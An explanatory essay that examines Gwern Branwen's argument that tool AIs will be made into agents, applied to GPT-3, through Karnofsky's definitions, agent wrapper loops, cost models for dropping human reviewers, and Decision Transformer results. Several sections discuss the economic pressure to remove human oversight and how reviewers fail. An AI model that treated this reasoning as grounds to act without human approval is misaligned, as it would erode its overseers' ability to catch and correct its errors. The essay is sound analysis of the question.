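# The argument that tool AIs will be turned into agents, as applied to GPT-3

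## What counts as a tool or an agent, and what GPT-3 was

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI built in 2020. A user gave it some text, and it produced more text that was likely to come next. It could not open a web page, send an email or run a program. Yet between 2020 and 2022, some people who wrote about AI safety expected GPT-3, or something much like it, to become an agent, a system that acts in the world by itself. They drew on Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in which he argued that systems that only answer questions will lose out to systems that act.

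Whether it was reasonable to expect a text predictor to be turned into an agent depends a lot on what "tool" and "agent" mean. Both words had fairly exact meanings before GPT-3 existed.

### Karnofsky's two steps

That sense comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worried about a vastly intelligent machine reshaping the world to suit a badly chosen goal. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it, partly because the Institute seemed to assume that an advanced AI would have a goal.

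Most software is a tool rather than an agent. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program gains nothing if the driver follows its advice, so there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

Karnofsky then wrote the contrast out as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. They part ways at the second step:

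- A tool displays the calculation to the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well.
- An agent executes A.

Tools and agents share the calculation, which is the only step that takes intelligence, so a tool can be as clever as an agent. Karnofsky thought a very clever tool would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent. Programmers can choose to display the result of a calculation wherever they can separate it from what follows, and according to Karnofsky nearly all modern software allows this. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson acted as an agent on television, but it could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead.

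But the inference also works in reverse. If a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, anyone who has a good tool can make an agent by adding that step.

Some people had objected that a tool must gather information to score its options, and that gathering information is already a kind of acting. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the program can display a recommendation to collect it, and a person decides. But Karnofsky also allowed the program to make a few safe look-ups by itself, and to gain more freedom over time as programmers drop particular steps of human review that have proved to work. So the best-known defence of tools already included a way to make them gradually less tool-like. Karnofsky meant this to be done cautiously, with experiments at every stage, but didn't say where to stop.

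A related idea is the oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An oracle and a tool look the same from the outside, but a tool in Karnofsky's sense has no wants. He complained that writers on oracles pictured an agent that had a goal of its own and was either locked in a box or carefully designed to want to give helpful answers.

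Not everyone accepted that this made tools safe. In the comment thread under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader pointed out that a very intelligent system's most useful plans would be long and complicated, and that people would carry them out without really understanding them. Another replied that a badly designed AI goes wrong in much the same way whether its makers call it a tool or an agent. Both objections are about safety and don't change the definition. A tool AI computes and displays an answer and leaves every action to a person, whereas an agent AI chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step.

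### GPT-3 as OpenAI released it

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which was ten times as many as any earlier language model of the same general type. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), using about 300 billion tokens of text from web pages, books and Wikipedia. All of this text existed beforehand, so the model's predictions could not change the text it was given next. A model with only this kind of training is called a base model.

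To produce a passage, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. People were surprised by how many tasks they could present as a text to continue. In few-shot prompting, the user writes out examples of a task, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. The model's parameters do not change. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. With the most examples, it did better than systems that researchers had trained specially for such questions.

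GPT-3's context window, the text it could take into account at once, held only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. The model also retained nothing from one use to the next. *PresAIse, A Prescriptive AI Solution for Enterprises* (2024) describes language models as stateless by default, meaning that they process each query independently of the others. When GPT-3 seemed to remember earlier lines of a conversation, it was because a program had pasted them back into the prompt.

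Outsiders used GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over the internet. OpenAI opened the API as a private beta on 11 June 2020 and described it as "text in, text out" (OpenAI, 2020). The company did not release the model itself, partly because models of this size are expensive to run and partly because an API let it cut off customers who misused them. It also reviewed every application before launch. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

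### Was it a tool?

GPT-3 looked like a tool by Karnofsky's test. It returned text and stopped, and whoever received the text decided what to do next. It also worked from fixed data, namely its training text and the prompt. Branwen, who was about as impressed by GPT-3 as anyone, granted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that it was "just" a text prediction model and steered no robots.

Philosophers came to a similar view. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, collected nine early reactions in July 2020. David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent", since it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, added that it had no stable identity. It took on whichever speaker the prompt introduced, praising science as Sarah, who likes it, and criticizing it as Bob, who thinks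 it is nonsense.

However, GPT-3 fits Karnofsky's definition less well than this suggests, because it met the half that concerns acting but hardly met the half that concerns calculating. Google Maps scores routes and picks the best, whereas GPT-3 had no parameter P for the quality of an action. When someone asked it for a plan, it produced the sort of plan that a document might contain at that point, good or bad. It also gave the user no list of options and scores to inspect, and Brown and colleagues say that the model's decisions are not easily interpretable. Karnofsky had expected tools to be safe partly because people could look into their reasoning.

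Chalmers also suggested that GPT-3 might be an engine "that can be used under the hood to drive many agents", in which case the larger systems are the ones to assess for agency.

### Putting a text predictor in a loop

The API returned its text to a program, and a program need not show the text to anybody. It can treat the text as a command. In outline:

```
repeat:
    observation = read the web page, file or inbox
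    prompt      = instructions + history + observation
    text        = call the model on the prompt
    command     = find the command in the text
    result      = execute the command     # a person can approve or refuse here
    history     = history + observation + command + result
```

Only one of these lines, the call to the model, would use GPT-3. The rest is a wrapper, which is ordinary code that feeds observations to a language model and executes what the model writes. If the wrapper never waits for a person, it is an autonomous loop.

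Karnofsky's two programs differ in the line that executes the command. If that line displays the command instead, the system is a tool like Google Maps. If it executes the command only after someone clicks "yes", a human is in the loop, so the system as a whole still counts as a tool. Without the click, the system is an agent, even though the model's parameters are unchanged. There are also intermediate cases, such as a wrapper that asks for approval before it spends money but otherwise acts without asking.

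Later systems follow this outline closely. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes a wrapper that repeatedly extracts the commands between two markers in the model's output, runs them, and appends the commands and their results to the prompt. *Memorix* (2026) describes the same cycle in current agents, in which the surrounding program intercepts the model's call instead of returning it to the user.

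These models had extra training for the purpose, which GPT-3 did not have in 2020. But a base model can also be used in the loop if the programmer writes the whole history as a document. In one experiment, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave a base model a short example session and then the real one, both written as alternating blocks headed "Observation" and "Agent". After an observation, the likely continuation is the agent's next command. This is few-shot prompting again, with commands instead of quiz answers.

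Someone could have run GPT-3 in such a loop from the day the API opened. It may not have done well, because two of its limits look serious. The first is its small context window, which had to hold the instructions, the examples and the history. Suppose the instructions and examples take 800 tokens and each round adds 150. The window is full after eight rounds, and the wrapper has to start discarding text. With the window of roughly 32,000 tokens used in the 2023 experiments, the same loop could run for about 200 rounds before that happened.

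The other limit was reliability. Brown and colleagues imagined a disinformation bot whose posts make sense 99% of the time. They wrote that it would save labour, but a person would still have to filter the output, which restricts the scale of the operation. The problem is worse in a loop, because each command acts on the results of earlier ones. If every step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the task, a task of 50 steps succeeds about 61% of the time and one of 100 steps about 37%. Real mistakes are often recoverable, so these figures are somewhat pessimistic. Unreliability was a decent reason to keep requiring a person's click in 2020, but it becomes a weaker reason as the model improves.

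### Three claims that ran together

Someone who said that GPT-3 would "become an agent" could mean that people would try to build agents out of such models, that the agents would beat tools in the market, or that the agents would have dangerous goals. People in the debate had often switched between these claims since 2012. One commenter on Karnofsky's post imagined that in 2080 any student with $200 of computing power could build a self-improving agent in a week, and concluded that the world needs a defence against unfriendly AI. This scenario makes it likely that somebody would build an agent, but it gives no evidence about what customers would choose. The agent is dangerous only because the commenter assumed it would relentlessly maximise a reward.

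The easiest claim to believe was that people would try to build agents, because only a few people need to try and programmers routinely automate things. A system administrator in the same thread described the routine of writing a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Before the API existed, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as taking "goal-directed actions" than as just making predictions. They named reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, as one of the promising next steps.

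This does not imply that the agents would have dangerous goals. Karnofsky had heard the argument that people would build agents in a race for power. He answered that, even if it were true, the remedy would be security measures to stop them, since people that reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendly goals. The inference is even weaker for GPT-3. Karnofsky's agent maximises P by definition, but the loop above contains no P, only instructions in English and a model that continues them. Such a system might book the wrong flight without asking, but it would take a separate argument to show that it would seek out ways to reach an outcome nobody had specified, or resist correction. A single badly built system could also be dangerous without any commercial success.

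To show that agents win in the market, one has to compare an agent with a tool and the person who uses it. The agent saves that person's time, but it also makes mistakes. The system administrator admitted that learning to build automatic processes that did not make a mess of everything had taken long experience and many errors, and that the processes could still surprise. Sellers also influence which applications reach the market. By September 2020 OpenAI was listing a human in the loop among the design choices that could make an application safer, and it could refuse an application it thought too risky. Hobbyists might then build many agents while paying customers kept buying tools, unless the advantage of autonomy was large enough to outweigh both the errors and the sellers' caution.

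## The 2016 argument that agents outcompete tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argued that agents outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is economic, because an agent saves the time and money people would otherwise spend checking its advice and carrying it out. The second is intelligence. He thought a system that chooses its own actions learns and reasons better than one that doesn't, so a tool would give worse advice even to someone who was happy to do all the acting. He concluded that a world of tools is unstable, since anyone who switches to an agent gains in both ways.

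The economic half of the argument was familiar by 2016. In 2012, a reader commented on Karnofsky's post that a program advising a human stock trader would lose to fully automated traders. Branwen called the economic half the most common objection to tools, but he considered the intelligence half more important.

### The reviewer as a bottleneck

Imagine a firm that has a program to recommend trades and an employee who approves them. Engineers can speed up the program year after year, but they can't do much about the employee. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, gives the limit. If a step takes up a fraction p of the total time, and engineers make that step s times as fast, the speed-up S of the whole process is

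```
S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

As s grows, S approaches 1/(1 − p) and never exceeds it. For example, eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by about 11%. (Branwen puts the limit at 10%, which is the share of time saved.) In Branwen's trading example, the program accounts for half the delay in each decision and a human overseer for the other half, so p is 0.5, and no improvement to the program can make the firm more than twice as fast.

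The pressure to remove the overseer grows as the program gets faster. Suppose the overseer and the program each take one second per decision. Removing the overseer then doubles the firm's speed. If engineers first make the program ten times as fast, a decision takes 1.1 seconds with the overseer and 0.1 seconds without, so removing the overseer makes the firm 11 times as fast. If the program is a hundred times as fast, removing the overseer makes the firm 101 times as fast. Branwen concluded that a firm may well replace people with an AI that is worse than them in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

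His figure of one half also understates how much a human overseer can slow the process. If the person needs a second and the program needs a thousandth of a second, making the program infinitely fast would speed up the process by only 0.1%.

However, high-speed trading suits Branwen's argument unusually well. Amdahl's law is about the delay in a chain of steps, and a trader who is slightly late may get a worse price or no trade at all. An insurance company can have ten people reviewing claims side by side, and its customers may not care whether they wait a minute or an hour. The company has to pay the reviewers, but it can weigh that cost against the mistakes they catch. Branwen's military example is more like the insurance company, because the problem was a shortage of people. He wrote that the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones,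 and that there were signs of human control slowly turning into a rubber stamp. Faster pilots would have helped only by reducing the number the Air Force needed.

Branwen also made a simpler argument, that customers want results more than advice. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and a car that took them there would suit them better than good directions. An investor wants money, and excellent advice about which stock to buy is only a means to it. The argument is strongest where the customer can say in advance what a good result would be, such as reaching a destination or making a profit.

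### When the reviewer makes things worse

A firm mostly keeps a reviewer to catch mistakes, so the reviewer may be worth the delay. Branwen's best reason for doubting this comes from advanced chess, in which a human and a chess program play as a team. According to him, grandmasters in the late 1990s chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s the human players, who were often not grandmasters, left most of the play to programs but still contributed a lot by choosing between the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, though, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. The humans' remaining work was largely to prepare openings before the game.

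In chess, a person working with a program can do worse than the program alone. The person could always accept the program's advice, but they may overrule it when it is right, and those mistakes can outweigh their useful contributions.

But people are also easy to replace in chess. The rules never change, a program can easily try out millions of positions, and the result shows who played better. Few jobs have all of these features. Branwen's other example, aviation, is weaker. He says that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and that it is unclear whether having a human pilot makes flying safer on balance. Accident records alone aren't enough to resolve this, because they leave out the flights on which a pilot took over from a failing autopilot and landed safely.

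Reviewers may also get worse at their job over time. Drivers who follow GPS directions every day lose the skill of finding their own way, and people who trust a system check less of its output. In a footnote that mentions GPT-4, and so dates from 2023 or later, Branwen adds that the people who rated answers for OpenAI were easily fooled by text that was fluent but wrong or outside their knowledge. If reviewers catch few errors, a firm loses little by doing without them, and keeping a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than Karnofsky hoped.

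### How much worse an agent can be

Branwen expected people to prefer agents systematically "unless they're considerably worse". He didn't say how much worse that would be, but a made-up example gives a feel for it. Suppose that reviewing a case costs c, that an error costs L, and that the error rate is higher by Δ without the reviewer. On average, dropping the reviewer saves money when

```
c > Δ × L
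```

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $200, a firm saves money by dropping the reviewer as long as the error rate rises by less than 2.5 percentage points (5/200). Suppose errors rise from 1% of cases to 3%. The extra errors cost $4 per case and the firm saves $5 on review, so the agent is cheaper even though it makes three times as many mistakes. If errors rise from 1% to 5%, the extra errors cost $8 per case, and keeping the reviewer is cheaper.

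The break-even point therefore depends on the loss per error. At $20,000 per error, it falls to 0.025 percentage points, or one extra mistake in 4,000 cases. A company that writes advertisements and a hospital that prescribes drugs could use the same model and reasonably make opposite choices.

The example also shows a second reason, apart from speed, why the pressure grows as models improve. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the model's errors. If the model gets 10% of cases wrong, the reviewer prevents errors in 8% of cases, which is worth $16 per case. If a better model gets only 3% wrong, the same reviewer prevents errors in 2.4% of cases. This is worth $4.80 per case, slightly less than the review costs, so the reviewer is no longer worth paying for. In late advanced chess, Δ was below zero, so a reviewer was not worth using even for free.

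Averages can hide rare disasters, however. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading went badly wrong. He wasn't surprised, because he thinks no such firm can stay profitable with many humans in the loop, so people may struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. But the case also counts against autonomy, because one such failure can wipe out years of savings, and a firm can only account for that risk if it has some idea how likely it is.

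Branwen accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together might slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He claimed only that "the pressure will always be there". This makes the economic half of his argument harder to refute but also less informative, because if most firms still had human reviewers in 2040, he could say that the pressure existed and something else was stronger.

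Firms can also have a person review only some cases. Suppose the better model gets 3% of cases wrong, and software can flag the riskiest tenth of cases, which contain 80% of the errors. Averaged over all cases, reviewing only the flagged ones costs 50 cents per case and prevents errors worth $3.84, a net gain of $3.34 over having no reviewer. Reviewing every case would instead produce a small loss. The system then acts alone nine times out of ten, so Branwen was right that autonomy would spread, but a person still looks at the cases most likely to go wrong. Trading firms do something similar when they let a program trade freely within fixed limits. Competition also may not favour broad agents. Eric Drexler forecast in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency.

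### The proof that agents can do whatever tools can

The intelligence half begins with what Branwen calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything that a tool can do, because it can restrict itself to giving answers. Where actions are no help, a good agent takes none and performs as well as the tool. Where they do help, it can perform better. In symbols, let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, A the set open to an agent, and V(π) the value of a strategy π. Since A contains all of T,

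```
max V(π) over A  ≥  max V(π) over T
```

The sign is "greater than or equal to", so the two could be equally intelligent, as Branwen acknowledges. He also states that the agent must have enough data to learn where its actions are useless, so that it can stop taking them, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Exploration means trying actions whose value the agent doesn't yet know.

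The horizon condition can easily fail. Suppose an agent experiments on 50 cases, at a cost of $1 each, and afterwards saves 10 cents on every case. The agent needs another 500 cases to recover the $50. A firm with only 200 cases would do better with a tool that never experiments.

### Choosing what to compute and what to learn from

The proof shows only that the best agent is no worse than the best tool. To argue that the agent would be better, Branwen goes through the many choices a system could make, all of which he counts as actions. He mostly has neural networks in mind.

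| Level | What the system chooses | Does it change anything outside the computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing an answer | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep going, what to fetch from memory | Usually not |
| Training | Which stored examples to study next, how much to adjust the parameters | No |
| Data selection | Which new examples to ask for | Sometimes, as someone may have to collect them |
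| Network design | How many layers to have, which types, and other settings | No |
| Environment | Moves in a game, experiments, movements of a robot arm | Yes, unless the environment is a simulation |

For example, a network with an attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of its input that matter most for the answer. Branwen credits attention with large improvements in translation and image recognition. Other networks take more steps on hard inputs than on easy ones. Their designers have to penalize each step slightly, because otherwise the network would run for as long as possible on every input.

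Statisticians have long known that such choices help. A medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. Researchers who take more measurements of whatever proves hardest to estimate can gain 50% or more over dividing their measurements equally. Even a little choice can help. If n customers each join a queue at random, the longest delay grows on the order of log n / log log n, but if each looks at two queues and joins the shorter, it grows only on the order of log log n. Looking at three or more adds little.

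Branwen takes his most striking figure from Burr Settles's 2010 survey of active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose a machine part fails above some temperature, and a program has to locate this threshold to within a small distance ε on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tests are run at random temperatures, the gap around the threshold is roughly 1/n after n tests, so the program needs on the order of 1/ε tests. If the program can choose the temperatures, it can halve the gap with each test by testing the middle of the range that must contain the threshold, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε) tests.

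For an ε of one thousandth, this means about 10 tests instead of about 1,000, and for one millionth, about 20 instead of a million. Settles also gives a Bayesian version, in which the number of examples falls from order d/ε to order d × log(1/ε), where d is the complexity of what the program has to learn.

These results are for toy problems, and real problems are messier. If a test occasionally gives the wrong answer, a single mistake can send the search into the wrong half, so the program has to run extra tests to check. More importantly, the program in the example can work without autonomy. It can display the next temperature and let an engineer run the test, as Karnofsky suggested a tool should do when it lacks data. The engineer would then run 10 tests instead of 1,000. So active learning is a good reason to let a system influence which data it gets, but only a weak reason to let it collect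 the data without asking.

### Learning from one's own moves

A person can't fetch the data when a system needs millions of examples, each of which depends on what the system did before. Gwern Branwen's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its network first learned to predict the next move in recorded human games, which made it a tool in his sense. It then played against itself, with victory as the reward, and tried out positions that never appear in the human games. Branwen says that this took it from a professional level to a superhuman one. In *2016 News*, his review of the year, he reports that AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and that a refined version then won 60 out of 60 fast online games against many of the top players.

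AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible moves while it played, so self-play was not the only reason for its success. But Branwen convincingly explains why learning from a fixed record falls short. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so a record of expert behaviour rarely shows how to deal with one. In Go, for example, a ladder is a long chase that a good player abandons early if it is hopeless. Programs that had learned only from human games could have serious trouble when an opponent played out a hopeless ladder, because those games contained no examples of it.

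Small errors can then grow. Branwen cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell, in which the losses of a system trained by imitation can increase with the square of the task's length. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each of 100 steps. If it recovers immediately, it spends an average of 0.1 steps off course. If it never recovers, because its training data contains no similar situation, the average is about five steps, or 50 times as many. A system that practises the task itself makes such errors during training and can learn to recover from them. Compounding errors matter for any model that learns from recorded text, including GPT-3, when a loop feeds the results of its own commands back to it.

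Some successes also almost never occur by chance. Branwen describes a data set of random movements by a robot arm that is supposed to pick something up. If, for illustration, success takes eight correct movements in a row, with ten possibilities each time, only one random attempt in 100 million succeeds. A tool that learns from such a data set would probably never see a successful grip. An agent can repeat and vary the movements that got it closest, so it gets near the goal much sooner.

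### The best agent and the one a firm can build

The superset proof is valid, but it compares the best strategies in each set. A firm gets whichever strategy its engineers can find with the data, time and computing power they have, and a larger set is harder to search. In Branwen's own chess example, the human partners always had the option of accepting the program's move and still lost games, although the same proof would show that a human partner never hurts a chess program. An agent can likewise fail to use its option of doing nothing.

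The proof is also hard to reconcile with the economic half of the argument. An agent that finds its actions unhelpful is supposed to fall back on giving advice, but advice is only useful if someone is there to act on it, and the firm saves money by not employing that person.

Branwen concedes part of this. He calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. He also admits that systems with more choices are harder to build, can take much more computing power to train, and sometimes need more data. He expects these systems to win eventually, as hardware improves and data sets grow. But firms buy what works now, so an advantage that only appears with ten times the computing power doesn't help a firm that can't afford it.

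A bigger weakness is how broadly Branwen uses the word "action". GPT-3 is a Transformer, a type of network that relies heavily on attention. If attention is a form of action, GPT-3 acted every time it finished a sentence, even though it only returned text. A company could adopt everything in the table except the last row and still sell a program that only displays answers.

Branwen would reply that there is no sharp line, because many layers lie between the core of a program and the outside world, and the program can do more with every layer that it models and controls. This may be true, but mistakes become more serious closer to the outside world. If a network attends to the wrong word, it gives a worse answer, which the user can ignore, but if a system sends money to the wrong account, the money is lost. So the gains from attention or from automated network design are poor evidence of how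 much a firm would gain by letting a system act without approval.

Branwen even disputes that Google Maps, Karnofsky's model example of a tool, is a tool. Google wants visits and advertising revenue, and Branwen has no doubt that it constantly tests variants of the program on its users. The program also changes the road traffic that it later measures, because drivers follow its directions. Congestion can get worse when each driver gets the route that is fastest for them alone. Branwen suggests that Google Maps has, in effect, turned into an agent with a hidden reward. He is right that a tool with millions of users can have effects nobody chose. But Google's employees do a lot of the goal-seeking, and drivers can still ignore the directions.

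Finally, a system can learn by acting and then work as a tool. For example, a Go player can check which moves a trained Go program rates highest and then play something else. If Branwen is right about intelligence, the most capable systems will be ones that learned partly from the results of their own choices. Whether firms then let those systems act unsupervised depends on the economic half of the argument, which concerns how much review, delay and error cost.

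### What Branwen added after 2016

Branwen kept revising the essay for years, so people who cited it in 2021 may not have read what he published in 2016. The current text refers to dozens of papers from 2017 and later. It quotes a January 2019 forecast by the AI researcher François Chollet that automated search would replace most hand-designed training tricks within ten years. Its remark that the Pentagon had begun to soften its promises about autonomous weapons also can't be older than 2019. Even a passage that cites nothing later than 2016 may have been added after that year.

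The essay's best commercial evidence is probably a later addition about YouTube. YouTube had recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to a system that uses reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a May 2019 talk, the method's lead author described it as YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. This supports Branwen's claim that a system which pursues a result can be worth more than one which only predicts. It is weaker evidence about the benefit of removing reviewers, because the old system had none and viewers chose what to watch under both systems.

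The argument about levels of choice, however, seems to go back to 2016. In his review of that year, Gwern was excited about networks that used reinforcement learning to design other networks, a development he had expected to take years longer. He also noted that researchers increasingly used such methods to control a network's memory and other components.

The essay's remark about GPT-3 was clearly added after 2016. It appears in a list of the dangers of tools, next to the idea that a clever enough tool might plan its own search for answers and come up with harmful plans along the way. Branwen writes that this seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents purely by predicting text. He also cites Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that chooses actions by sequence prediction, so at least part of the passage dates from 2021 or later, and it isn't evidence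 that he foresaw GPT-3 in 2016. Nor does the remark directly support either half of the argument, since a model that can imitate an agent may still be slower, more expensive or less accurate than a tool with a competent user. If anything, GPT-3 seemed to count against the intelligence half, because it had learned so much from a fixed collection of text, though Branwen later defended the argument by pointing out that agents had written the text.

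## Whether GPT-3's ability without action counted against the argument

GPT-3 was a difficult case for the intelligence half of Branwen's argument, which says that a system learns better if it chooses its own actions. GPT-3 was probably the most general AI system of 2020, and it had chosen none of the text it learned from. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from its own moves, could only play Go.

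Comparing GPT-3 with systems that learned language by acting isn't fair, because by 2020 nobody had trained one with as much computing power. GPT-3 shows how far a system can get without acting, which a reader of the 2016 argument would probably not have guessed, but it doesn't show that acting is useless to a learner. In 2023, one forum writer who still expected AI systems to become agents admitted to being surprised, because they had assumed that so much general ability would require agency.

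Branwen did have an answer. He gives it only as an aside in his essay, but he spelled it out in later forum comments.

### Text as a record of what people did

People write to get things done. They ask for help, give instructions, argue and record their moves in a game. A large collection of text is therefore partly a record of how agents behave.

To predict the next word of such a record, a model has to predict what the writer will do. If a chess transcript stops after White's twentieth move, the best prediction is the reply a player of Black's strength would make. Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour, and Branwen counts GPT-3's training as a case of it.

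The last step is that a model which can predict an agent's next move can also make that move, if a wrapper executes its output. Branwen has compared GPT models to Gato, a single network from Google DeepMind that learned in 2022 to predict both text and recordings of video games and robot movements. Gato worked much like GPT-3, except that some of its outputs moved a robot arm.

These steps are mostly sound, but Branwen goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where he says that imitation learning is also reinforcement learning, of the "batch" kind, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recordings. However, the usual batch methods use the rewards in those recordings, and GPT-3's training had none. The model got as much credit for predicting bad advice as good advice, and if the chess transcript comes from a beginner, the correct prediction may be a blunder.

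Text also has the gap Branwen pointed out in records of expert Go. A published proof, for example, leaves out failed attempts. Forum threads about broken software show people finding and fixing mistakes, but most finished documents don't.

The bigger problem is that the defence weakens the argument it is meant to support. If GPT-3 learned from records of agents, it benefited from experiments that people had already done. Somebody had to act to produce that knowledge, but the 2016 argument was about whether the learner should act, and a tool that can read about people's experiments has less to gain from running its own.

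The argument survives only as a claim about the limits of prediction. A system that learns by predicting what people did might reach roughly their level, and might then have to act to get further. AlphaGo fits this pattern. The limit is harder to locate for text, because a model can combine what millions of different people knew.

### A sequence predictor that aims for a score

Branwen's aside refers to *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which trained a GPT-style network to predict recorded actions and then used its predictions to act.

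Each recording is a series of steps, and each step has three parts: the return-to-go R̂, the state s and the action a. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step until the end of the recording. With r for the reward at each step and T for the last step, the network reads

```
R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, ...      where  R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + ... + r_T
```

Since the return comes before the action, the network learns which actions tend to appear in good runs and which in bad ones. To use it, a person enters a high return as the target. The network predicts the action that fits this target, a program executes the action and subtracts any reward from the target, and the cycle repeats.

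In the simplest demonstration, the model had to find the shortest path through a network of points after training only on random walks. Each step spent away from the goal scores −1. Suppose one walk goes A, B, C, D, goal, and another goes E, B, goal. If the model aims for the best total score it has seen from each point, it follows the first walk from A to B and then the second from B to the goal, a route that neither walk took.

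In a harder test, Key-to-Door, the player has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. The only reward comes at the end. Chen and colleagues again trained on random movements, and measured how often each method succeeded:

| Method | 1,000 random runs | 10,000 random runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Imitating only the successful runs | 69.9% | 95.1% |
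| Conservative Q-Learning, a reinforcement learning method for fixed data | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Imitating all runs | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Moving at random | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Plain imitation did no better than the random movement it imitated. The information about rewards made the difference, so Branwen's remark that imitation is reinforcement learning too needs a large qualification. GPT-3's training was closer to plain imitation, though GPT-3 imitated people who mostly knew what they were doing. A user could also supply something like a target return in words, for example by starting the prompt with a line saying that the following answer won a prize.

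But the results support Branwen on exploration. If 3.1% of random runs succeed, 1,000 runs contain about 31 successes to learn from. When success is as rare as in his robot-arm example, even 10,000 runs would almost certainly contain none, and entering a high target wouldn't help. For four Atari video games, the data came from another system's learning by trial and error rather than from random play. Chen and colleagues used 500,000 of the 50 million steps that system took while learning.

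The method's results were also uneven. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player, it scored 106 on Pong but only 15 on Qbert, where Conservative Q-Learning scored 104. On a set of simulated robot tasks it averaged 56.1, while a system that imitated only the best tenth of the recordings averaged 56.7. So aiming for a score sometimes did little more than imitate the better examples. But no one had to find out which fraction of the examples to keep, and the method did much better than imitating the best tenth on three of the four Atari games.

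When Chen and colleagues gave the network only the current step, its score on Pong fell from 106 to 2.5. They suggest that the earlier steps help it identify which player it is imitating. GPT-3 used its prompt similarly when it wrote as Sarah or as Bob.

In these tests, a Decision Transformer's scores tended to follow the target the user entered, so a user who entered a low target could expect a worse game. The system as a whole pursues a goal, but the user sets that goal, and the model has no built-in preference for high scores. This is good evidence that people can turn a predictor into an agent, but weak evidence that a predictor has goals of its own.

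### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who had co-written an essay on AI takeover with Benjamin Edelman in 2022, drew a different lesson from pretrained language models, which he called "intelligence forklifts" in 2023. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no desire to lift anything. The models similarly supply intelligence to their user, which may be a person or another program.

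According to Barak, about 99.9% of the computing power behind a system like GPT-3.5 goes into training the predictor. A light "adapter" then turns the predictor into a chatbot or an agent that trades stocks. The adapter consists of further training on examples, some reinforcement learning from human ratings, and prompts. On this view, tools and agents specialise rather than compete, with the predictor supplying most of the ability and the agent built on it determining how that ability is used.

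His reason is that intelligence grows with the amount of computing power and data that goes into training, and prediction can absorb far more of both. Nobody, he wrote, can put a model through 3.6 trillion training steps by having it act and wait for rewards. (He presumably meant 3.6 trillion predictions, because each adjustment of the parameters covers many tokens.)

Waiting is less of an obstacle than this suggests. A million copies of a model, each taking one simulated action per second, would take 3.6 trillion actions in about 42 days. The stronger point in Barak's favour is that a model learns little from each reward. A model that writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem might learn only whether its answer was right, while a model that predicts 10,000 tokens of existing text gets a correction at every token.

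Barak agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them. He didn't claim that a human must always stay in the loop, or that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He also accepted that a model like GPT-3 can become an agent through further training or even through a prompt. These views barely challenge the economic half of the 2016 argument, though he and Branwen could still disagree about what makes an AI product intelligent.

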